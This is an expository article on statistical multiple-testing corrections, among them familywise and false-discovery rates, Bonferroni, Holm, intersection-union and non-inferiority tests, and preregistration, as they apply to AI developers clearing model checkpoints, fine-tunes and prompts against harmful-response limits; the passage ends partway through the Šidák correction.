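# Controlling error rates when AI developers test many model variants, checkpoints and prompts

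## How testing many versions of a model produces errors

Multiple testing is the statistical problem that arises when someone runs many tests and acts on the results that stand out. Any test can mislead by chance, so running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will. Developers of AI language models face this problem whenever they test several versions of a model for safety or dangerous capabilities and then choose, release or write about one of them.

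A developer that tests many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training, can mistake a chance result for a safer model. Suppose a company wants a model that complies with fewer than 10% of harmful requests, and it puts the same 400 requests to each of 20 checkpoints. Nineteen comply with between 8% and 13% of them, and one complies with only 28, or 7%. A standard test of that checkpoint alone would suggest that its true rate is below 10%, because a checkpoint with a true rate of 10% would comply with 28 or fewer only about 2.4% of the time. But if all 20 checkpoints have a true rate of exactly 10% and their results vary independently, at least one will comply with 28 or fewer about 38% of the time.

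### What developers vary

Here, a variant is any version of a model that a developer tests separately. It can be a checkpoint, a fine-tune (a copy with some further training), or the same model with a different prompt or set of tools. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, take the same broad view of agents (AI systems that take actions). They argue for comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, rather than the model alone.

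Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the tests behind their release, shows how much a large developer varies what it tests. Anthropic ran its chemical and biological weapons tests on several checkpoints, which it calls "snapshots", including a helpful-only version that lacked the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also gave the final model harmful requests with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before the user's message. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% without the system prompt and 99.53% with it. The margins of error were 0.73 and 0.08 percentage points, respectively, so luck does not explain the gap. Because variants can differ a great deal, developers have good reason to test many of them.

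Developers also change their tests. For one test of resistance to attack, Anthropic replaced the model that grades the results, dropped two tasks, added seven and settled on eight runs per model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

Each of these choices multiplies the number of variants. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists five levels of reasoning effort for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A developer with six checkpoints, each in an ordinary and a helpful-only version, with and without a system prompt, at five levels of effort, has 6 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 120 variants. The harmful requests in Anthropic's tests span 16 policy areas and seven languages, or 112 combinations. Looking at each combination separately for all 120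 variants would give 13,440 results to pick from. The problem can appear even when a developer runs only part of this grid.

The number of comparisons between variants grows even faster, since m variants form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 pairs for twenty checkpoints. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores, and data on individual questions might have separated more of the models.

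### What a single test can get wrong

A test score estimates how often a model would comply with harmful requests of a certain kind, using the 400 requests as a sample. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically is from the true value. For a true rate p and n independent requests, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.5 percentage points when p is 10% and n is 400. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. For the checkpoint that scored 7%, the interval is roughly 4.5% to 9.5%.

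A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may give grounds to reject. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the checkpoint's true rate is 10% or more. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of refusals, tests the null hypothesis that a given model, in a given language, is equally likely to refuse under each of five prompt cues.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Where the null covers a range, such as "10% or more", the calculation uses the borderline value. The tester rejects the null when the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, called a here and usually set at 0.05. The best checkpoint has a p-value of about 0.024. Because the calculation assumes that the null is true, the p-value cannot be the probability that it is true, though people often misread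 such a figure as a 2.4% chance that the checkpoint is over the limit.

A false positive means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. In the example, this is a false clearance, in which the developer declares a checkpoint to be under the limit when it is not. A false negative means failing to reject a null that is false. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative, and it depends on how far the true value is from the null. With 400 requests and a level of 0.05, a checkpoint passes if it complies with 29 or fewer. True rates of 6% and 8% are both under the limit, but a checkpoint at 6% will pass about 87% of the time and one at 8% only about a third of the time. More requests would raise the power. A stricter level would make false positives less likely but would also lower the power.

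If the null hypothesis is that a new model is no worse than the old one, a positive result is evidence of deterioration, not of safety. A false positive is then a false alarm, and a false negative leaves a real deterioration undetected. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored worse on hateful content in tests that combine images and text, but that the drop was not statistically significant. This means chance could plausibly account for the drop, but it is weak evidence that the model did not get worse unless the test had enough power to detect a drop that would matter.

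### Two ways to count errors across many tests

Suppose a developer runs m tests. Each null hypothesis is either true or false, and the developer either rejects it or does not, so every test falls into one of four cells:

| | Not rejected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis true | U | V | m₀ |
| Null hypothesis false | T | S | m − m₀ |
| Total | m − R | R | m |

V is the number of false positives and T the number of false negatives. The developer can see R, the number of rejections, but not how R divides into V and S.

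The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among all the positives, with the share counted as zero when there are none:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The difference between the chance of any false clearance and the share of clearances that are false matters most when many of the clearances are correct. A developer might test 100 variants, of which 90 are exactly at the limit and 10 are well below it, using a test with a 5% false positive rate and 90% power. On average, the developer will clear 4.5 of the 90 wrongly and 9 of the 10 correctly, so about a third of the clearances will be false. Unless the tests are closely correlated, at least one false clearance is close to certain. If the developer instead cleared 40 variants and 2 of those clearances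 were false, the share would be only 5%, but two unsafe models would still have been cleared.

When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR and the FWER are equal. Every rejection is then false, so the share of false positives among rejections is 1 whenever anything is rejected, and its average is the probability of at least one rejection. In all other cases the FDR is no larger than the FWER, as *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of statistical notes, points out. Tolerating some false positives can therefore increase power considerably.

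John Tukey and Henry Scheffé developed much of the familywise approach in the early 1950s for experiments that compare the averages of several groups. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995. It suited fields such as brain imaging, where a researcher may run many thousands of tests and can accept a few errors among the findings.

### How fast the risk grows

The familywise error rate is easy to work out when the tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true. A single test at level a avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a. Independent probabilities multiply, so m tests all avoid one with probability (1 − a)^m. The probability of at least one false positive is what remains:

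FWER = 1 − (1 − a)^m

At a = 0.05, this gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive for 6 tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. The average number of false positives in m tests is m × a, which is 1 for 20 tests and 5 for 100.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran 60 tests of whether particular kinds of prompt edit were associated with better or worse performance. By chance alone, about three tests would have p-values below 0.05. Eleven did, and two of those remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Because 11 is well above three, some of the other nine associations may well be real too, but the uncorrected p-values don't show which ones.

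The relevant count is the number of tests behind a single decision. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Adjusting for Multiple Comparisons* (2020), guidance from a US government evaluation team, sets a 5% limit on the chance of any false positive across all the hypotheses that support a single policy decision. By that standard, the developer with 20 checkpoints would apply the limit to all 20 tests together, because they inform one decision and any of them could produce a false positive.

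### Why variants of one model fail together

The formula assumes that the variants are independent, but they are not. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and changing the prompt doesn't change the weights at all. Developers also usually test the variants on the same items with the same grader, so an unusually easy set of requests makes all of them look safe at once.

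Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. These figures are for knowledge questions, not refusals, but checkpoints from a single training run are probably at least as similar to each other as models from different companies are.

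Running the test again reduces only some of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from sampling a model's answers and noise from the choice of questions. A developer can average away the first by sampling more answers, but repeated runs on a fixed set of questions don't reduce the second, which all the variants share.

Correlation of this kind lowers the familywise error rate. For 20 one-sided tests at the 5% level, with normally distributed results and the same correlation between every pair, the chance of at least one false positive is:

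| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | about 34% |
| 0.9 | about 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

The error rate falls back to 5% only at a correlation of 1, when the 20 tests are in effect one test. The average number of false positives is still one per 20 tests, because averages add up whether or not the tests are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, most sets of 20 tests produce no false positives, but those that do produce about seven on average. A developer who sees seven checkpoints pass together may take that as seven pieces of evidence, when it could be one lucky set of requests.

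In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six pairwise comparisons produced at least one false positive in 19% of runs, which is less than the 26% expected if the tests were independent but almost four times the intended 5%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, and three still did after correction for multiple comparisons.

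Using the same questions for every variant helps when the aim is to compare variants with each other. Each question's difficulty affects both variants in a comparison, so much of its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired test, which analyzes these differences question by question, can therefore detect smaller gaps.

Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, even when the checkpoints are similar. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured this fluctuation within training runs and found that averaging over checkpoints made comparisons between models more reliable on most benchmarks. On a grammar test in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a training method seemed to gain 2.93 points at one checkpoint but lost 0.28 points when scores were averaged over six checkpoints. Averages over other tasks in the same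 study were much more stable, so the size of the problem depends on the benchmark.

### Wrong decisions and exaggerated scores

Picking the best of many results can lead to a wrong decision, such as clearing a checkpoint that is really at the limit. It also makes the chosen checkpoint look safer than it is, even when the decision is right. Suppose that all 20 checkpoints have a true rate of 9%, which is under the limit, so clearing any of them is correct. If each is measured independently on 400 requests, the lowest measured rate will average about 6.3%. A developer who publishes that figure understates the model's rate of harmful responses by almost three points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and methods that limit wrong decisions do not remove it on their own.

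The exaggeration can be large on small tests, because their scores vary more. On 36 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models, mentions a test that ranked its candidates differently once it grew from 36 samples to 500.

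## Stating the claim and the family of tests behind it

A developer that has tested 20 variants against a limit might claim that all 20 are below it, that a variant that passed is safe to release, that at least one is dangerous, or that the newest improved on its predecessor. Chance can make each claim wrong in a different way, so the same results may need a multiple-testing correction to support one claim but not another.

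| Claim | When it is false | Resulting error | Correction for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant is below the limit | At least one is at or above it | False clearance | None, if every variant has to pass |
| A variant that passed is safe to release | That variant is at or above the limit | False clearance | Needed |
| Some variant is dangerous | All are below the limit | False alarm | Limits false alarms, but hides real dangers |
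| A variant improved on its predecessor | It is no better, or worse | False claim of progress | None for one comparison named in advance; needed for one picked from several |

### Clearing one variant

Suppose the limit is a 1% rate of harmful responses, and the developer clears a variant only if it gives no harmful responses to n independent prompts. A variant exactly at the limit passes with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299 (4.95%). Clearing one variant at the 5% level therefore takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure and notes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to meet it.

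Lower limits need many more prompts, with 2,995 for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. For very rare harms, this kind of testing stops being useful. Kaur calculates that for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half that rate. A developer worried about harms that rare needs other evidence, such as attacks designed to succeed against unsafe models and fail against safe ones.

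The 299 prompts also have to be roughly independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests do not count as 300 independent prompts, because a variant that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. A harm rate depends on the model and on how the testers choose prompts and score responses, so "below 1%" means little unless the developer also states the prompts and the grader.

### Clearing every variant

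Now suppose the developer wants to claim that all 20 variants are below 1%, perhaps because its staff will be free to use any of them. It tests each variant on 299 prompts and makes the claim only if no variant fails on any prompt. It does not need to correct for running 20 tests. If the claim is false, at least one variant is at or above the limit, and the developer can make the false claim only if that variant passes. That variant has at most a 4.95% chance of passing, and requiring the other 19 to pass as well cannot raise the chance of a false claim. This holds whether or not the variants' results are independent of one another.

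Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union (variant 1 is over the limit, or variant 2 is, and so on), and the developer rejects it only if every separate test rejects, which is the intersection. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger 1980; journal version 1982) develops the theory for products that must meet several quality standards. A buyer accepts a product only if it passes a separate test on each standard, and Berger showed that this rule holds the risk of accepting a bad product at exactly the chosen level.

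The drawback is that good variants often fail. If every variant's true rate of harmful responses is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, each has a 74% chance of producing none in 299 prompts. If the results are independent, all 20 will do so only about 0.25% of the time. Even at a true rate of 0.01%, all 20 would pass only 55% of the time, because the claim requires all 5,980 responses to be harmless.

The developer can avoid most of this by using more prompts and allowing a few failures. With 773 prompts per variant and up to three harmful responses allowed, a variant whose true rate is at the 1% limit still passes just under 5% of the time, but 20 variants with true rates of 0.1% all pass about 85% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing, since otherwise it could raise that number to suit the results.

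*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that more powerful tests of a union null exist. These tests are not monotone, so a better result on one variant can turn a pass into a failure, which would be hard to defend in a safety rule.

### Releasing one that passes

Developers more often want just one variant to release. If a developer tests each of 20 variants on 299 prompts and releases one with no failures, there are 20 chances for a bad variant to pass. When all 20 have failure rates exactly at the limit and their results are independent, at least one will pass about 64% of the time.

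A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each of the 20 variants. Meeting that level takes 597 clean prompts per variant, or 11,940 in all. Because variants of one model tend to pass and fail together, the uncorrected risk will usually be lower than 64%, but the developer seldom knows by how much. The correction works for any degree of correlation.

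Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a search of this kind with 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed an uncorrected 5% test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by 100 reduced the rate to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent, so the 97.5% figure is higher than a developer should expect from neighbouring checkpoints.

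A release decision often combines both kinds of claim. A developer may want the model it releases to be below the limit in each of seven languages, and may have 20 variants to choose from. That makes 140 tests, but the developer only has to correct for the 20 variants, because choosing among them raises the risk of false clearance. The number of languages does not raise that risk, because a variant has to pass in all seven.

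Zhang and colleagues also describe a procedure that needs fewer test prompts. The developer searches as widely as it likes on development data, settles on one candidate and tests only that one on fresh data. If the candidate fails, the developer keeps the existing model and the attempt ends. Because the final test covers only one variant, 299 clean prompts are enough.

### Raising an alarm

If the claim is that some variant is dangerous, a stricter test makes the developer more likely to miss a real danger. Suppose a normal variant gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts and a dangerous one to 3%, and the developer tests each on 500 prompts. At the 5% level, the developer flags any variant that gives ten or more harmful responses. This flags a normal variant about 3.1% of the time and a dangerous one 93.3% of the time.

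If the developer tests 100 variants and applies a Bonferroni correction, each test has a significance level of 0.05% and the threshold rises to 15 harmful responses. A dangerous variant will reach 15 only 53.6% of the time, so the correction raises the chance of missing it from about 7% to 46%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object to strict corrections for this reason. They propose a framework for uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. They argue that in these studies, overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false positive, the error behavioural scientists usually worry about most. They therefore recommend using lenient corrections and publishing both raw and corrected p-values. They also want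 studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. Even the uncorrected test above has slightly less power than that.

How lenient to be depends on what happens after an alarm. Without a correction, 100 normal variants will produce about three false alarms on average. These do little harm if an alarm only leads to a second test. The developer could test each flagged variant on 500 new prompts and act only if it again gives ten or more harmful responses. A round of 100 normal variants would then produce about 0.1 false alarms on average, and a dangerous variant would still have an 87% chance of failing both tests. This is far better than 53.6%, and the second test would add only about 1,500 prompts in a typical round without a dangerous variant.

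If an alarm stops a release or triggers a report to a regulator, three false alarms per round would be expensive, and staff might start to ignore alarms. The developer then has more reason to correct for multiple testing, and should use enough prompts to restore the statistical power lost to the correction.

The advice to correct leniently applies only when a positive result indicates danger. In a clearance test, a positive result indicates safety, so a lenient correction would let more unsafe variants through. A developer that cited Vaccaro and colleagues to justify uncorrected clearances would be reversing their argument.

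### Claiming that a variant improved, or got no worse

A claim that one variant is better than its predecessor needs no correction if the developer named the pair and the measure beforehand. A claim that a variant is the best of ten does need one, because any of the ten could have come out on top. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) makes this distinction for public rankings of AI agents. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, form 45 pairs. Huang found five stable differences using a separate 95% interval for each pair and a minimum gap of two points, but none remained when the intervals allowed for all 45 comparisons together.

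Developers often make the weaker claim that a new model is no worse than the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking in nine categories of disallowed content, using deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI describes the two models as "on par" and writes that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". For tests with images, it similarly writes that "minor regressions are not statistically significant".

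GPT-5.5 scored higher than its predecessor in three of the nine categories and lower in six. In the extremism category, the share of acceptable responses fell from 1.000 to 0.925. OpenAI lists the scores without sample sizes or margins of error and does not name the categories in which the regressions were significant. A score of 0.925 could be 37 out of 40 or 74 out of 80. Under a standard test (Fisher's exact test), the drop from a perfect score would be significant with 80 conversations per model but not with 40. The models may be on par, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence of that when the sample size is unknown.

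A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin, which is the largest decline it could accept. The null hypothesis is that the decline is at least that large, and the developer has to reject this before it can say that the new model is no worse. This means the whole confidence interval for the decline has to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. A developer that only wants to avoid finding a problem needs only part of the interval to lie there.

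In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model's score has fallen by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A developer that releases the model unless it detects harm will release it 56% of the time, while one that requires proof of non-inferiority will release it about 0.08% of the time.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the first rule worse, because it makes harm harder to detect. In a simulation with 512 examples in each of 32 areas, one area had declined slightly more than the margin allowed. A developer who looked for significant harm and corrected for the 32 tests released the model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 92.7% when there was only one area to test. When every area had to pass a non-inferiority test, the harmful release rate was 2.6%. Requiring every area to pass is another intersection-union test, so it needed no correction.

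Sometimes a change in either direction matters, as when a developer claims that a compressed model behaves like the original. The developer can then use two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a fall as large as the margin and the other to rule out a rise that large. Because both tests have to succeed, each can use the full 5% level. This is equivalent to requiring that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lie entirely within the margin on both sides.

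The margin should be the smallest difference that could change a decision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, used two percentage points, on the grounds that no smaller difference could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. ReAct, a setup in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions, had a statistically significant difference from the baseline, but it was within two points, so the effect was probably real though too small to matter. Of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks, 4 met the test for equivalence.

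*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested what language models can report about their own internal workings. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been significant, so the study reported the smallest margin within which its data could establish equivalence, rather than choosing a margin itself. Readers can compare that figure with the margin they would accept. A developer deciding on a release still needs to set its own margin beforehand, because otherwise it can always find one that its model meets.

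Few developers of compressed models state an equivalence margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None of the claims had a numerical margin set in advance. The answers to individual questions on the tasks behind each claim were also unreleased, so nobody else could run the equivalence test.

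These tests need more data than developers might expect. If two models are equally good overall, the number of items needed to rule out a loss of m with 80% power at the 5% level is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

where d is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Singh found a typical d of 14% for compressed models. Ruling out a two-point loss then takes 2,164 items, and ruling out a one-point loss takes 8,656. Singh presents these as the requirements for TOST, but they fit a one-sided test. With 2,164 items, both halves of TOST succeed together only about 60% of the time, and 80% power would take almost 3,000 items.

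Two variants can also have similar average scores but differ on many individual problems. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems and found a gap of 0.58 points. But one version alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone solved 8.5%. Two variants with the same refusal rate could also fail on quite different requests. If some of those requests are much more dangerous than others, the developer should test the more dangerous ones separately.

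### What belongs in the family

The tests that a correction covers are called a family, and statisticians have argued for decades about which tests belong in one. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against correcting at all in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that corrections treat chance as the default explanation for everything a researcher observes, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Corrections also make researchers miss real effects, and Rothman thought it better to follow up leads that may turn out to be wrong than to dismiss them.

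This approach is a reasonable way to look for danger, because a checkpoint with an odd result deserves a second look whether or not the result remains significant after correction. It is a poor basis for release decisions, because there the developer acts on the result instead of following it up.

Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that nobody has to believe that chance explains everything. Even if only two null hypotheses in a study are true, the familywise error rate can be almost double the intended level. Frane proposes collecting more data to make up for the loss of power. That is easier for a developer, which can often write more prompts, than for an epidemiologist, who has to find more patients.

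Another objection is that the family has no natural boundary. If a researcher corrects for all the tests in a paper, why not for all the tests in a career? Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) take this objection seriously in *Dealing with multiple testing*. If the family were all the tests in one paper, researchers could avoid correction by splitting their results across several papers. They give the example of a cancer drug study that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, which a Bonferroni correction raises to 0.07. The researchers would not have needed the correction if they had named that characteristic as their main interest beforehand. A second group that received data on that characteristic alone could have called the same result significant. Frane accepts that families are "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of sample size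 or significance level.

The psychologist Mark Rubin makes a narrower argument in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024). He agrees that a correction is necessary when a researcher will draw a conclusion if at least one of several tests is significant, but argues that a researcher who draws a separate conclusion from each test does not need one, because each conclusion has only one chance to go wrong. Twenty such tests may have a 64% chance of producing at least one error, but the error rate for each hypothesis is still 5%. Rubin's later paper, *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), extends the dispute to researchers who run several tests and report only the ones they like.

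In *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"*, the statistician Jelle Goeman (2022) criticises an earlier version of Rubin's position. Goeman considers 20 tests of whether different colours of jelly bean cause acne. Under Rubin's rule, a researcher with one uncorrected positive result may conclude that green jelly beans cause acne, but not that at least one colour does, although the second statement follows from the first. Goeman also points out that a familywise error rate covers any mixture of true and false null hypotheses. If two colours really did cause acne, uncorrected tests of the other 18 would still have a 60% chance of producing at least one false claim. Goeman would accept uncorrected tests only if the researcher presented all the results side by side with equal emphasis.

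Rubin and Goeman would both correct for multiple tests when a developer will release whichever variant passes. Rubin would correct because the developer is acting on "at least one" positive result, and Goeman because it is singling out one result from many. They disagree when each variant has its own decision, for example if 20 teams each release or withhold a separate product. Rubin's 5% rate is then the right one for a customer who uses a single product. A safety team responsible for all 20 should correct, because it would care about the chance of any false clearance.

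As a practical rule, a family contains every test whose result could have led to the same claim or decision, wherever and whenever the developer ran it. If a developer always planned to release the best of 20 checkpoints, the tests of all 20 belong to one family, even if it splits them across four reports. Hundreds of unrelated tests run in the same month don't belong to that family. The Office of Evaluation Sciences applies a similar rule, but only to hypotheses that its analysts have declared confirmatory in advance. It does not correct exploratory tests.

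The words "could have led" matter because a developer can face a multiple-testing problem after running only one test. *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, by Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken in American Scientist, explains that researchers who let the data guide their choice of analysis have many potential comparisons, even if they never consciously search through them. Suppose a developer looks at refusal rates in seven languages, notices that one has improved and tests only that one. It could have chosen any of the seven, so the family has seven tests.

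Defining the family after seeing the results is risky for the same reason. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrects for eight highlighted comparisons but acknowledges that these were chosen after the results were available. If the eight were highlighted because they stood out from a longer list, a correction for eight is too small.

When it is debatable which tests belong in a family, a developer can try several groupings. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attaching an image changes a model's refusals, grouped 69 tests into nine declared families. Correcting within families changed the status of only two results. The main finding also survived a Bonferroni correction for all 69 tests at once. A finding that survives correction across the widest reasonable family does not depend on where the boundaries are drawn.

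Defining the family does not settle how serious each kind of error is. Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, rejects both the view that researchers should never correct for multiple comparisons and the view that they almost always should. Pawitan and Sjölander likewise think it makes no sense to fear one type of error more than the other without knowing the context.

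### What to write down before testing

Preregistration means recording the plan for a study, with a date, before seeing any results. A plan for the release example might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The variant we release has a rate of harmful responses below the limit |
| Limit | 1%, with at most a 5% chance of clearing any variant at or above it |
| Variants | Checkpoints 1 to 20, each with the system prompt that customers will get |
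| Prompts | 597 per variant, drawn at random from a named pool that played no part in training |
| Grader | A named model and version, with its full instructions |
| Exclusions | Drop a prompt for all variants if two reviewers judge it harmless before seeing any response |
| Stopping rule | Run all 597 prompts once for each variant; do not retest a variant that fails |

Recording the claim and the variants before testing defines the family of tests. The results still need a correction for multiple testing, although many researchers believe that planned tests are exempt. Planning 20 tests does not make them less likely to mislead, but it does let everyone know how many there were.

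The grader belongs in the plan because a small change in scoring can shift results by more than any difference between variants. Singh rescored one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A developer that could choose between such filters after seeing the scores would have more results to pick from.

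Excluding prompts carries a similar risk. GPT-5.5's score for hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The explanation is plausible, and it was sensible to investigate. But if a developer looks for faulty prompts only where a score is bad, it will remove only the errors that make the model look worse. It can avoid this by setting the exclusion criteria beforehand and applying them to every category and variant.

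The stopping rule matters even for a single variant. A variant at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts. If the developer allows a second try with 299 new prompts after a failure, the overall chance of passing rises to almost 10%. Merely planning to collect more data can change whether a result is significant. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a researcher whose first 100 observations give a p-value of 0.036, but who would have collected 100 more if the result had not been significant. Keeping the overall error rate at 5% under that plan requires a stricter threshold, which this result does not meet.

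Publishing plans for dangerous-capability tests can be hazardous because they may describe how to get harmful help from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute keep these plans in a restricted registry and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. Plans also sometimes have to change, for example when a grader turns out to be broken. Singh's audit recorded each deviation from its plan as a dated amendment.

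## Familywise methods, which limit the chance of even one error

After settling on a claim and the family of tests behind it, a developer needs a rule for deciding which results to act on. Familywise methods keep the probability of even one false positive in the family at or below a chosen level, usually 5%. They suit release decisions, where one false clearance can put an unsafe model into use.

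Suppose a developer has ten fine-tunes of a model, labelled A to J. For each one, the developer tests the null hypothesis that its rate of harmful responses is at or above the limit, so a small p-value is evidence that the rate is below the limit.

| Fine-tune | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

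At the 5% level, the main procedures clear different numbers of fine-tunes:

| Procedure | Fine-tunes cleared | What it assumes about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7 | Does not limit the familywise error rate |
| Bonferroni | 2 | Nothing |
| Šidák | 2 | Independence, or some kinds of positive dependence |
| Holm | 3 | Nothing |
| Hochberg | 3 | Independence, or some kinds of positive dependence |
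| Fixed sequence | 0 to 7, depending on the order | The developer chose the order before seeing the data |
| Romano-Wolf | 4, if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8 | Enough data to estimate how the tests are related |

All of these start from p-values, so the p-values have to be valid. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, treat the choice of a finished model's settings as a multiple-testing problem and describe several ways to calculate them. For yes-or-no results, they give the exact binomial p-value. If a fine-tune gives s harmful responses to n independent prompts and the limit is L, then

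p = Σ (n choose j) × L^j × (1 − L)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to s

A looser formula, exp(−2n(L − r)²), where r is a measured rate below the limit L, works for any score between 0 and 1 but is very weak for yes-or-no data. For the checkpoint that complied with 28 of 400 requests, tested against a 10% limit, it gives a p-value of 0.49, while the exact p-value is 0.024. Here, the choice between the looser formula and the exact calculation matters far more than the choice between Bonferroni and Holm.

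Familywise corrections also don't fix bias in the grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that tests on raw scores from a language model judge produced too many false positives, even when the judge agreed closely with human raters. If a grader misses 30% of harmful responses, a fine-tune with a true harmful-response rate exactly at a 10% limit would have a measured rate of about 7%. In a test on 1,000 requests, with a Bonferroni correction for ten fine-tunes, it would pass about three-quarters of the time.

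### Bonferroni and Šidák

The Bonferroni correction tests each of m hypotheses at level a/m. With ten fine-tunes and a = 0.05, the threshold is 0.005, so A and B pass. Multiplying every p-value by ten and comparing the results with 0.05 gives the same answer.

The proof takes two steps. Let m₀ be the number of fine-tunes that are really at or above the limit. Each of them passes with probability at most a/m. The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because adding them up counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

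FWER ≤ m₀ × a/m ≤ a

The union bound holds however the events are related, so the guarantee holds even if the variants are correlated. But the method can be stricter than necessary. If only four of the ten fine-tunes are over the limit, the chance of a false clearance is at most 4 × 0.5% = 2%, although the developer was willing to accept 5%. Overlap between the events reduces the chance further.

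The ten levels don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to 5%. A developer with a clear favourite could test it at 3.2% and the other nine at 0.2% each, provided the developer sets these levels before seeing the results.

The Šidák correction replaces the union bound with the exact formula for independent tests. Setting 1 − (1 − b)^m equal to a and solving for the level b of each test gives

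b = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/m)

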